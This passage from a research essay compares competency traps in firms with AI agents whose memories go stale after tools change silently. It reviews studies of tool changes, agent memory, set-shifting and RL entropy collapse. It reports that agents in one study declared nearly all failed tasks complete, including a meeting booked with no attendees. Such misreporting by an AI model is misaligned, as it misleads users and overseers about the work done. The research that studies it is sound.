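None of these studies measures the share of failures that learning caused, but they narrow the range. The most plausible candidates are firms that could have responded to a change but floundered anyway. In King and Baatartogtokh's totals, firms could have responded in 47 of the 77 cases and floundered in 48, so both were true in at least 18 cases (23%) and at most 47 (61%).

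Not all of those firms misjudged the change. Some were protecting profitable sales, as the disk drive makers were, and others may have decided that the new market was not worth entering. Among the firms that could not respond, a few may have lost the ability through long specialization, as GCA's engineers did. But a sawmill that could not make plastics was no worse at it than any other beginner, so its experience did not harm it.

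In the disk drive industry, at least 57% of the delay came from protecting existing sales, so mistaken beliefs, missing skills and all other causes explain at most 43%. This figure covers the timing of one change in one industry, and it depends on the assumption that managers foresaw the market correctly. Learning from past success is probably the main cause of a minority of failures, though it may contribute to many more. The evidence for a larger share comes mostly from firms that researchers chose to study because they had failed.

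## What can evidence from firms tell us about AI agents?

Established firms sometimes fail because of what they learned from success, though this is probably the main cause of only a minority of failures. Anyone who concludes from this that AI agents will fail in the same way is arguing by analogy, inferring from the known similarities between firms and agents that they are probably alike in this respect too. Such arguments have sometimes led to discoveries, but some are worthless.

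### When an analogy supports a conclusion

The number of similarities between firms and AI agents is a poor guide to whether findings about firms apply to agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

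In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, with the known case on the left and the new case on the right. In 1785, for example, Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. These features match across the columns, but the argument depends on whether the items in the left column are connected to one another, for instance whether having a moon helps the earth to support life. Hesse required a causal connection of this kind. She also rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack something essential to that connection.

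The causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too, although nobody knew what connected the properties. Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the test therefore allows other clear connections, such as a mathematical proof. It requires that something connect the shared features to the conclusion in the known case, and that no critical difference break that connection in the new case. Reiss (2017) explains that a difference matters if it concerns a feature responsible for the causal relation, so differences in digestion matter to a claim about a poison, but differences in fur colour don't.

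Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) deals with cases where researchers can't experiment on what they care about. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes the book's main example, aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce. Aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to humans, they compared how the three species break the poison down. The first stage is similar in all three. In the second stage, mice detoxify the poison very effectively, while rats and humans do not, so the rat is the better guide. Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. Researchers compare the steps at which the two cases are most likely to differ, without needing to know the whole process in the new case.

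In a reply to Steel, *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (Guala, 2010) suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without comparative process tracing. But firms and agents have such different parts that, without it, there would be little reason to trust an extrapolation from firms to agents. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) raises the separate problem that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern of results. Experienced agents and established firms might both do badly after a change, but for different reasons.

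### The mechanisms compared

| What holds firms back | Does an agent have it? | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing results only for the options they choose | Yes | The agent sees replies only to the requests it sends |
| Reusing what worked | Yes | Past conversations, notes and saved skills |
| Limited attention | Yes, in a different form | The context window |
| Getting better at a method with practice | Sometimes | Agents that rewrite their own skills |
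| Averaging a long record of results | Sometimes | Agents that keep success rates |
| Pay that rewards the old kind of work | In part | Rewards during training, but no bonus afterwards |
| Managers' careers and influence | No | The firm that runs the agent |
| Shareholders and existing sales | No | The firm that runs the agent |
| Money already spent on factories or equipment | No | The firm that runs the agent |

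Firms and AI agents are most alike in reusing what worked and in seeing only the results of their own choices. As Xu and colleagues point out, developers give agents conversation histories, memory files and saved scripts so that the agents can repeat earlier successes. An agent that always calls a tool in the same way learns nothing about other ways of calling it, just as the repair shop learned nothing about procedure B.

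Limited attention is a looser match. *Artificial Organisations (2026)* calls the limits of an agent's context window "directly analogous to human bounded rationality", the idea that people have too little attention, memory and time to consider everything. But a context window only limits how much text the model can take in, whereas Kasper's engineers overlooked the gap mechanism because years of work on contact aligners had taught them to look elsewhere. The renamed calendar field was in a tool definition that the agent had just received, so lack of room doesn't explain why the agent ignored it.

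Agents have something like incentives. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares for-profit firms with systems of language-model agents, and treats the agents' reward function, the rule that scores their behaviour, as the counterpart of the employment contract. Rewards during training can leave a model with habits, much as a bonus for film sales can leave employees with habits. But an agent with fixed weights receives no further rewards once it is in use, and it has no promotion to lose if the old method turns out to be obsolete.

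The people who run the agent may well have something to lose. A department head who won a larger budget because of an agent's good record has a reason not to report that the agent has begun to fail, and a supplier may not want its shareholders to find out. An outdated agent could therefore stay in use for the same reasons as an outdated product, even if retraining it would be easy.

Because of these differences, even if we knew exactly how often experience ruins a firm, we could not use that figure to estimate how often it would make an agent fail. Much of the delay among disk drive makers came from protecting existing sales, and an agent has none to protect. It also lacks the assets that kept some firms in business when they were slow to learn, such as the typesetter makers' typefaces.

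### Theory carries over more easily than history

The bandit results apply to any agent that keeps an average of each option's past results and picks the option with the highest average. The agent doesn't have to resemble a firm, because the same equations describe both. The longer such an agent has succeeded with an option, the longer it takes to give that option up after a change. We only have to check that the agent works this way, which is easy for a program that stores success rates but hard for a language model that reads a list of past results.

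Firms and programs also resemble each other partly because theorists described firms in terms taken from computing. Csaszar and Steinberger (2022), in *Organizations as Artificial Intelligences*, reviewed more than 100 works on organizations that draw on ideas from AI, including search, heuristics and exploration. For example, the idea that a firm behaves differently when its results are below target closely parallels how a thermostat works. Csaszar and Steinberger attribute the borrowing to real structural similarities, since both fields study artificial systems that pursue goals.

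If theorists modelled firms on computer programs, the comparison between firms and AI agents is more natural but weaker as independent evidence, because we would expect their models to suit programs. The histories of real firms are more independent of AI, but in them the effects of learning are hardest to separate from those of customers, profits and careers.

### Copies, resets and shared faults

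The operator of an agent can do several things that no manager can, such as deleting the agent's notes to make it a novice again, or restoring yesterday's version if a recent change to the notes made the agent worse. Restoring an old version does not help after a regime change, though, because the old version no longer works. Deleting all the notes also removes those that are still correct.

Researchers can also compare an experienced agent with a novice copy of itself. Xu and colleagues built small calendar, task-list and mail services, each in two versions that differ in one detail. One group of agents does an earlier task and a final task on the same version, so their experience is valid. A second group does the earlier task on the other version, so their experience is out of date. A third group does only the final task. The researchers run every comparison in both directions, so neither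 version is always the newer one. They count an earlier attempt only if it succeeded.

Nothing like this is possible with firms. To find out whether Ford's success with the Model T made its changeover harder, we would need a second Ford with the same factories and staff but no memory of the Model T. Studies of real firms can only compare companies that chose their own experience. However, the novice agent also has a history, because it shares the experienced agent's trained weights. To test the effect of training, researchers need an earlier saved version of the weights or a network that starts from scratch.

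Copying an agent also raises the risk that every company using it fails at once. Suppose ten firms each have an independent 30% chance of missing a change. On average three miss it, but the chance that all ten do is about six in a million, so customers can almost always find a firm that adapted. If ten companies instead use identical copies of one agent, the average is still three, but the chance that all ten miss the change is 30%. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because their outputs vary at random and their notes differ.

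Nobody has firmly established how strongly copies of an agent fail together after a change. Xian and colleagues cite an analysis in which failed runs contained "highly conserved failure modes", meaning that the same kinds of failure recurred. They find this encouraging because developers can design a remedy once they know the cause. They also note that agents can share one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organizations. If one agent saved an outdated instruction there, every other agent could use it immediately, and a correction would spread just as fast.

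Speed is also a limited advantage for agents, because it shortens the time they take to switch but doesn't reduce the number of failures before they do. In the earlier bandit example, an averaging learner that had completed 1,000 trials needed just over 2,000 more to switch. A bank that buys four companies a year would take about 500 years to make that many acquisitions. An agent that handles 500 bookings a day would take about four days, but if only 30% of its bookings still succeeded, about 1,400 would fail before it switched.

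### Do groups of agents behave like organizations?

The security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue in *AI & Humans*, a January 2026 essay, that groups of agents behave in surprisingly human ways. They cite a study in which thousands of agents, left to chat with one another, settled into echo chambers. They also describe a research tool built by Anthropic, in which a lead agent assigns searches to others. Anthropic learned that the lead agent has to divide the work well, state clear objectives and let the others share their results directly, which is close to standard management advice.

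This evidence gives some support to applying organizational research to agents, but most of it concerns how to divide a task, not what happens when a successful method stops working. The echo chambers are more relevant because they resemble March's simulation, in which members agreed too soon. Schneier and Sanders also acknowledge that the likeness may be "more nurture than nature", because developers take inspiration from humans when designing AI.

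A second argument is that machine learning could make the firms that use it more short-sighted. Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, propose that replacing human decisions with statistical models leaves an organization with less varied routines and less understanding of why they work. Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a company with 100 applications for a job. A model trained on past hiring decisions can pick five candidates in seconds, but it may pass over an excellent applicant who doesn't fit the pattern. The company then never sees that person's work, so it can't discover the mistake. The argument is theoretical and concerns rigidity in the firm, which could increase even if the software were easy to update. Balasubramanian says the research did not consider generative AI.

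*Knowledge Activation (2026)* applies the competency trap directly to agents. It proposes storing a software organization's proven procedures as skills for its agents to use, and warns that an organization with a skill for nearly everything may fall into the trap. It names three sources of exploration: agents without a suitable skill fall back on general reasoning, agents have more freedom in low-risk work, and staff contribute new skills from experience. Falling back on general reasoning would not help in the situation that matters most here, where the agent has an inferior or outdated skill.

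Xian and colleagues call a system of language-model agents "fundamentally different from a human organization", although they want engineers to borrow organizational principles. Agents have no bodies or human upbringing, and they don't keep consistently to their assigned roles over a long exchange. These differences are real, but by Reiss's rule they count against the analogy only if they affect the mechanism being compared. Lacking a body does not obviously stop an agent from repeating an old request. But managers at Kodak and Polaroid might have held on to film partly because of their careers, and agents have no careers.

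Ghosh (2026) gives a more specific reason for caution in *Frontier Autolab*. Ghosh built a simulated company from language-model agents and had it make strategic decisions in a series of eras beginning in 1990. Ghosh says it is unknown whether such organizations inherit the long-run failures of human firms, because most evaluations last only minutes. Simulating past decades is also difficult because the models' training data includes which companies won. A simulated camera maker that clung to film might be imitating accounts of Kodak, while one that abandoned film might be using hindsight. Testing agents on a newly invented change to a calendar service avoids this problem, because the change does not appear in their training data.

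Even a clean test can't show that agents and people fail for the same reason. Xu and colleagues liken their agents' behaviour to the Einstellung effect, in which people who have solved problems by one method keep using it when a simpler one is available. For example, chess experts keep looking at a familiar solution while they report searching for a better one. Xu and colleagues "make no claim about a shared mechanism" behind the resemblance.

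### Five predictions

The evidence from firms is only an analogy, so it can do little more than show that competency traps in AI agents are worth investigating. It does not make them probable. The analogy is still useful because researchers can test agents directly, and it leads to five predictions about what happens after a regime change.

1. Experienced agents do worse than novices. This follows from the reuse of what worked, if the agent doesn't first check that it still works. A fall in the experienced agent's own success rate is not enough to confirm it, because the changed task might simply be harder. The novice has to do better on the same task.

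2. The harm grows with the amount of experience. Formal models imply this for a learner that averages its whole record, but not for one that gives recent results a constant weight. The evidence from firms is also divided. Illinois banks with more experience from the distant past were more likely to fail, but the number of earlier deals had no clear effect by itself in Zollo's study of acquisitions.

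3. Varied experience protects. An agent that has used several calendar services with different field names has more reason to check the name each time. Zollo found that variety in past deals offset the harm from overconfidence. But banks that had faced many different generations of rivals were more likely to fail, so the kind of variety may matter.

4. Success before a change does not predict success after it. In the aligner industry, a different firm took the lead after each of four changes in design. To test this in agents, researchers can measure the adaptation gap, an agent's success rate on a task minus its success rate on the same task in a changed environment. An agent that falls from 90% to 50% has a gap of 40 percentage points, and one that falls from 70% to 60% has a gap of 10 and ends up ahead. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use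 changes that suit this purpose. Each one keeps the goal the same, makes false an assumption behind a successful attempt, and leaves the task solvable. This is probably the least secure of the predictions, because a more capable model may do better both before and after a change, even if its experience does it some harm.

5. Agents often see the change but do not revise their approach. Ghosh summarizes the corresponding theory about firms, which is that they perceive distant opportunities but commit themselves close to what they already do well. Polaroid noticed digital imaging early and still built its plans around prints, though film profits may have been the reason. An agent has no film profits, so if it does the same, habit alone must be able to produce the behaviour, at least in agents. Researchers also have to decide what counts as seeing. An agent that mentions the new field name in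 its written reasoning and then uses the old one is a clearer case than an agent that merely had the new name somewhere in its context.

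## Do agents with memories of past work fail when their tools change?

When a tool changes silently, an agent that has used it before usually fails at a task it usually completes without that experience. Xu and colleagues measured this in *Experience Rot*, the study with the renamed calendar field, using six language models and 12,624 runs. Experience rot is their term for an agent repeating its own earlier, correct use of a tool after a silent change has made that use wrong.

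### Novices and experienced agents on the same task

Some changes rename "attendees" to "guests", replace an event's end time with its length, or replace the priority "urgent" with "p0". The rest keep a number's range but change its meaning, so that priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other, or day 0 is Monday in one and Sunday in the other. Such differences also occur in real software. Python counts weekdays from Monday and JavaScript from Sunday, and published interfaces for the to-do service Todoist differ on whether 1 or 4 is the highest priority.

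As with the renamed field, the service accepts every outdated request without an error and interprets numbers according to its current version. The agent can search the current documentation at any time and call a read tool that shows in plain words what the service has stored. The documentation is complete in some runs, but in others it gives only a range, such as "an integer from 1 to 4", and omits which end is the highest.

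The table shows how often agents completed the final task with no experience, with experience of the current version (valid), and with experience of the other version (out of date).

| What changed, and where the agent could read about it | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
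| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Meaning of a number, only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |

The first row shows why developers give agents memories. In those runs, the user explained the numbers during the earlier task ("priority 4 is the highest") but not during the final one. Agents that hadn't done the earlier task relied on their own assumptions. They always succeeded when the service counted January as month 1, but only 40% of the time when it counted January as month 0. After a change, every experienced agent first used the old meaning, so the 23% are all agents that later found and corrected the mistake.

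This row is a harsh test because nothing the agent could read before acting revealed the new meaning. A careful human assistant who heard last week that 4 is the highest priority would also enter 4, and could be blamed only for not checking the result. The failures in the third row are harder to excuse, because the agent could see "guests" in the tool definition and the task still failed in about half of the runs.

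The averages also combine very different results from individual models. With complete documentation, a full tool definition and out-of-date experience, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5% of runs, GLM-5.3-Flash in 70%, and Qwen3.8-Flash in all of them.

### The agents stop checking

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of the runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Experienced agents searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid. They could not tell valid experience from invalid experience, and they mentioned the earlier task about equally often in both cases.

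Old documentation left over in the conversation doesn't explain the failures. In the tests that changed a field's name or an event's structure, agents completed 135 of 144 earlier tasks without opening the documentation. In 61% of these runs, their first request in the final task still used the old field. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field and used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The agent clearly saw the change but didn't revise its approach, as research on firms would predict, though Xu and colleagues report only one such run.

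Recovery depended almost entirely on whether agents checked the result. With complete documentation and full tool definitions, agents that made an outdated request succeeded in 94 of the 97 runs where they then read back the stored record, and failed in 183 of the 184 where they did not. Qwen3.8-Flash used the old version in 88% of its first requests, so it was no better than most of the other models at avoiding the mistake. It succeeded because it read back every write, which MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never did.

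The agents reported nearly all of their failures as successes. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, 92% did. In one run with complete documentation, MiniMax-M3 told a user that it had scheduled a security review with Paul and Maya, but the stored event had no participants.

These false reports also undermine the remedies from the bandit models. Giving more weight to recent outcomes helps a learner recover sooner from a change, but only if it records its failures as failures. An agent that calculates its skills' success rates from its own reports would count each empty meeting as another success and become more confident in the old request.

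### More experience and other kinds of memory

Agents' success rate with out-of-date experience fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. With valid experience, it stayed between 97% and 100%. The models' weights didn't change between tasks, so the decline came entirely from the longer conversation. Documentation searches, already rare at 4% of runs, stopped.

This fits the prediction that harm grows with experience. But a tendency to continue a repeated pattern would have the same effect, so this is not evidence that the models average their past results as the bandit learners do. Ten tasks is also a very short history compared with the years a firm spends on one technology.

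Many agents keep their experience outside the conversation, so Xu and colleagues tested three other forms of memory. They made the memory necessary by having the final request refer back to the earlier one, for example by using "my review panel" instead of two names. Without the earlier task, agents completed 3% to 10% of these requests.

| Where the agent keeps its experience | Success, valid | Success, out of date |
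|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages in the same conversation | 100% | 47% |
| A memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
| The three best-matching entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| A saved script (skill) with a note | 91% | 61% |

The agents almost always remembered the right people. When their experience was out of date, between 95% and 100% of their first requests had the right content, and the errors were in the form of the request. An agent with an outdated memory still did far better here than one with no memory because it knew who was on the panel, so deleting all of its notes would have been a poor remedy.

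### What the remedies cost

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the final task. Each call to the model takes time and money. A task with valid experience takes 2.9 calls when the documentation is complete and 3.1 when it is incomplete.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% |
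| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | not tested |
| The same instruction, beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | not tested |
| The documentation itself, beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | not tested |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% |
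| Service returns the stored record after every write | 79% | 4.6 | not tested |

The system prompt is the standing text that tells a model how to behave throughout a conversation. When it included the instruction to search the documentation, agents complied in 98% of earlier tasks but only 4% of final ones, which left them worse off than with no instruction. They had already read the documentation once and apparently saw no need to read it again. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote that it could search again but already knew the format. When the same instruction came at the end of the user's request, every agent searched.

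Agents that read the current documentation almost always used the new version (99%). Most experience rot is therefore a failure to notice the change, rather than a preference for the old method or an inability to learn the new one.

However, agents can have evidence of a mistake and still not notice it. When the service returned the stored record after every write, 77 runs still failed. In 59 of them, the record showed the mistake, but the agent did not try again.

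Reading the documentation for every request also adds work when nothing has changed. When the agent's experience was still valid, the instruction raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to about 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to read by 40%. Suppose an agent's experience is out of date for one task in 100. Over 100 tasks, the instruction adds about 62 model calls and prevents about half a failure, so preventing one failure takes roughly 115 extra calls. That is worthwhile if the failure is a missed medical appointment, but perhaps not if it is a wrong label in a to-do list.

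Reading back the result is the only tested remedy that helps much when the documentation is incomplete. It also took the most calls, 10.6 per task, more than three times as many as a task with valid experience, and almost a third of the tasks still failed. Because the agent checks the result only after acting, it can correct a calendar entry but cannot take back an email or a payment.

### Why earlier tests missed the problem

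Researchers who study agent memory often write the agent's history themselves instead of letting the agent do the earlier work. Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same tasks. When the experience was out of date, the agent succeeded 88% of the time after a hand-written history and 46% of the time after its own work. In the hand-written history, the agent makes a correct request, reads back the record and confirms it.

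The agents copied the whole procedure in the written history, including the check. They read back their first write in 84% of runs, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. When the researchers removed the check from the written history, the read-back rate fell to 17% and the success rate fell to 58%. A researcher who writes a tidy example can therefore teach the agent to check its writes, and would then measure only about a fifth of the harm.

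The experiment has limits. The services are small and artificial, and only one detail changes at a time. Real services often change in several ways at once, and some changes produce error messages that would alert the agent. Most of the six models are small or fast, and all of them ran in the same minimal harness, while some commercial harnesses have their own verification steps. The researchers fixed most of their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes the results with complete documentation more trustworthy, but they did not do so for the runs with incomplete documentation. They have not established why experienced agents stop checking.

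### When memory helps

Studies that find a benefit from memory mostly test agents in environments where old methods still work. In *Memp* (2025), an agent did better at simulated household tasks as it retrieved more records of past procedures, until the improvement levelled off. The rules of the tasks stayed the same, so a procedure that had worked once would normally work again.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, described the behavior behind both the benefit and the harm of stored memories. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output closely resembles the stored output. They call this experience-following. They tested an agent that answers questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that detects network attacks, mostly with the older model GPT-4o-mini.

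The health-records agent answered 17% of questions correctly with a fixed memory of 100 examples. When it stored everything it did, accuracy fell to 13%, because it copied its own mistakes and then stored the copies. When it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones, accuracy rose to 39%. But filtering out mistakes would not have prevented the calendar agent's failure, because its outdated request was correct when it was stored.

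Xiong and colleagues also tested a rule that deletes a record after several uses if the average result is poor. This raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 39% to 43%. But the rule, like any learner that averages its whole history, would be slow to delete a record with a long run of successes after a regime change. Their test of abrupt change reordered the tasks so that one type followed another, and the agents lost little performance. However, the right way to do each task stayed the same, so this was closer to a covariate shift than to a regime change.

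*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that memory still helped after the tools changed. The benchmark contains 123 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. One language model rewrote the tools in several rounds, and another scored agents from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 scored 7.23 on the original servers and 6.24 after five rounds of changes. Adding a memory module raised its score on the changed servers to 6.71, recovering nearly half of the loss.

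Most of the changes would not have hurt an experienced agent, because the model that rewrote the tools had instructions to keep old requests working. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. Before the change, it asked for tickets between the two cities and got a perfect score. Afterward, the tool's description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes, so it did that, searched only two stations and scored 5. An agent that repeated the direct request from memory would probably have done better, since that method still worked and had only become less obvious.

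Real tools do not always stay compatible. Liu and colleagues examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that 22% of the tools in the first versions had disappeared by the latest ones, and developers had modified another 33%.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, tested harsher changes. They built successive versions of an online shop, first adding tools, then adding shortcuts, then removing some tools. Five models worked without memory, with full records of earlier runs, or with summaries of those runs. With full records, four of the five models made fewer tool calls, but only two completed more of their work. The share of work completed fell from 50% to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and stayed at 61% for GPT-5.

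DeepSeek-V3.2 was the exception, improving from 50% to 54% with full records and to 57% with summaries. Small differences deserve little weight here, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored 53% without memory and 68% with full records on the original shop, before anything changed. Still, experience-following would lead us to expect agents to save effort without succeeding more often when some of their experience is out of date.

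### Detailed records or general rules

In the calendar experiment, performance fell less after the change for agents with written notes than for agents that could see the whole conversation. The agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, in 24% to 34% of runs compared with 2%. This may be because a note can leave out a field's name, so the agent has to look it up. But 60% to 73% of the memory files did record the old field or value, and Xu and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

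They cite Hu, Long and Wang (2026), who similarly report that detailed records can hinder an agent on new tasks, while abstract procedures transfer more reliably. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) also found that agents searching for a relevant procedure in a new setting got more consistent results from summaries that left out the names of particular objects.

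Storing general rules drawn from past work can also cause failures. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent draws a faulty rule from its work, acts on it, and then draws the same rule again from the results, so deleting the original rule doesn't end the cycle. They propose storing only what the agent did and what happened, and working out new guidance for each task. This approach succeeded more often than the other memory designs they tested and used the fewest model calls on average. In the online shop, Claude Opus 4.5 likewise did slightly better with full records and slightly worse with summaries. Li and colleagues attribute the worse result to summaries that overgeneralize about which tools exist.

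These findings are easier to reconcile if we look at which details each memory leaves out. Leaving out a field's name is useful because the current tool definition supplies it, but leaving out the date or circumstances is harmful because the agent can no longer tell when a rule applied. *MetaDecomp* (2026) gives an example in which the task differs rather than the tool. A memory from simple household tasks covered finding an object, picking it up and putting it down. When the agent used this memory for tasks that also required cooling or cleaning the object, it skipped that step. Memories from the longer tasks included every step of the simple ones and did help with them.

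### Outdated facts about people

Agents also store facts about their users, and these go out of date even when no tool changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg, so a good assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

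The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of the questions correctly. In the easier scenarios, where both remarks concern the same fact, it recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked directly whether they still held. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, as in a request for a bicycle maintenance plan "since" the user rides every day, it resisted the assumption only 30% of the time. So a model can identify a memory as outdated when asked about it, but still act on it when a request assumes it is true.

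Most of the separate memory systems in the study did no better than the plain model they were built on. The best, LightMem, usually found the new information but rarely used it to correct the old. When it stored new remarks, its closest matches included the outdated entry in about 60% of cases, but it marked only 3% of those entries for an update. Chao and colleagues then built a prototype that checks, whenever new information arrives, which old memories are still valid. It raised accuracy from 9% to 68% with the same model.

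*PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar method that tracks which memories depend on which others, so that a change of address would also cast doubt on the restaurants the agent had suggested near the old one. Searching for relevant memories cannot do this, because an outdated memory may be just as relevant to the request as a current one. The method keeps outdated entries as history instead of deleting them. These systems need new information before they can correct a memory, and a tool that changes without notice may provide none until the agent looks at the result of using it.

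### Mental set and failures that the agent can see

Xu and colleagues compare experience rot to the Einstellung effect, in which people's familiar method still works. The effect is therefore more like a strict competency trap than a failure after a regime change. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a closer match. A person sorts cards by an unexplained rule, learning only from whether each choice was right, and the rule then changes without warning.

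*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted this test for four models. Each agent had three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, and only one group worked reliably at a time. Unlike the calendar service, a failing tool returned a failure message. Group A worked at first, and group B replaced it at turn 16. From turn 41, B kept working, A worked again, or C worked for the first time, depending on the run.

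When B kept working, the agents completed 80% to 100% of their turns. When C became the reliable group instead, GPT-5.5 completed 87%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. Visible failures did not guarantee that an agent would switch. Returning to A was easier for all four models, possibly because they had seen A succeed. C had never been reliable before, so an agent that had tried it would mostly remember failures, as in the hot stove effect.

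GPT-5.5 completed so many turns partly by calling several groups at once. After C became the group that worked, only a quarter of GPT-5.5's calls went to it, but Ye counted a turn as complete if at least one call reached the group that worked. Calling several groups protects an agent against a change it has not identified, but it wastes many calls and would be dangerous with tools that send messages or spend money.

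Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently and to switch groups after a failure. The score for this comparison is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group of tools after each shift, so 1 is perfect. It rose from 0.14 to 0.86 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.38 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only from 0.25 to 0.32 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 0.13 to 0.15 for MiMo-V2.5. The two more capable models could evidently switch once given a rule. The same rule would not have helped the calendar agent, because the tool that had "succeeded" most recently had just stored a meeting with no attendees.

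## Does training on success make an agent worse at changing its approach?

The calendar agents relied on conversations and notes, but a model's weights also reflect a much longer history, its training. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each result, and the actions that led to success become more likely. After enough of this, the model might have learned one approach so thoroughly that it can't switch when that approach stops working.

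Training on success tends to narrow the range of approaches a model tries. This does not necessarily make the model worse at coping with abrupt change, because a model that shows little variety on familiar tasks may still try something else when its usual approach fails.

### How rewards narrow a model's choices

One widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

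advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in the failed ones.

Researchers measure the resulting concentration by policy entropy. A policy, π, gives the probability of each response y that the model might produce to a request x, and its entropy is

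H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

If a model has only two approaches to a task and uses each half the time, its entropy is 0.69. If it uses one of them 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.33, and at 99% it is 0.06.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, discuss an approximation, which Cui and colleagues derived earlier, for how one update changes the entropy:

change in H ∝ −Cov(log π, advantage)

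The covariance is positive when responses that are already likely also earn above-average rewards. Training then makes those responses even more likely, and entropy falls. When a rare response earns more than the common ones, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

Suppose the model uses approach A 90% of the time and approach B 10% of the time. If A succeeds more often, entropy falls from the start. If B succeeds more often, entropy rises until the model uses the two equally, then falls as it comes to favor B. Low entropy therefore shows that a model has settled on an approach, which could be the better or the worse one.

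A model can only be rewarded for an approach it tries. If it has a 2% chance of trying an approach on each attempt, it has a 28% chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts. That falls to less than 2% if the chance per attempt is 0.1%.

This could matter a great deal after a regime change. Suppose the usual approach stops working and only the rare one succeeds. If none of the 16 attempts uses the rare approach, all 16 fail. Every reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, not even that its usual approach has failed. The bandit learners, by contrast, lowered their estimate of an option each time it failed.

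The calculation leaves out training on other tasks, though, which changes the same network and may make the rare approach more common. The problem also arises only if the developer keeps training the model after the change. An agent with fixed weights has to find the new approach by reasoning about what it sees.

### Does the variety disappear in practice?

Entropy often falls sharply during training on mathematics problems, a pattern called entropy collapse. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a feedback loop. Once a model becomes slightly more confident in a few correct solutions, it produces them more often, so training has more chances to reinforce them. As the model improves, it also produces fewer failures that would counteract this.

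The proposed remedy is to leave successful attempts out of training whenever entropy falls below a target. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter one, and training kept producing improvements for up to four times as long.

Some loss of variety may come from chance alone. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, analyse a model that trains on its own responses and gets the same reward for all of them. If the model has two equally good approaches and uses each half the time, it might happen to use one of them ten times in 16 attempts. Training on those attempts makes that approach a little more common, and the next group of attempts starts from the new proportions. A single update can raise or lower the entropy of the model's responses, but under the paper's assumptions it falls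 on average.

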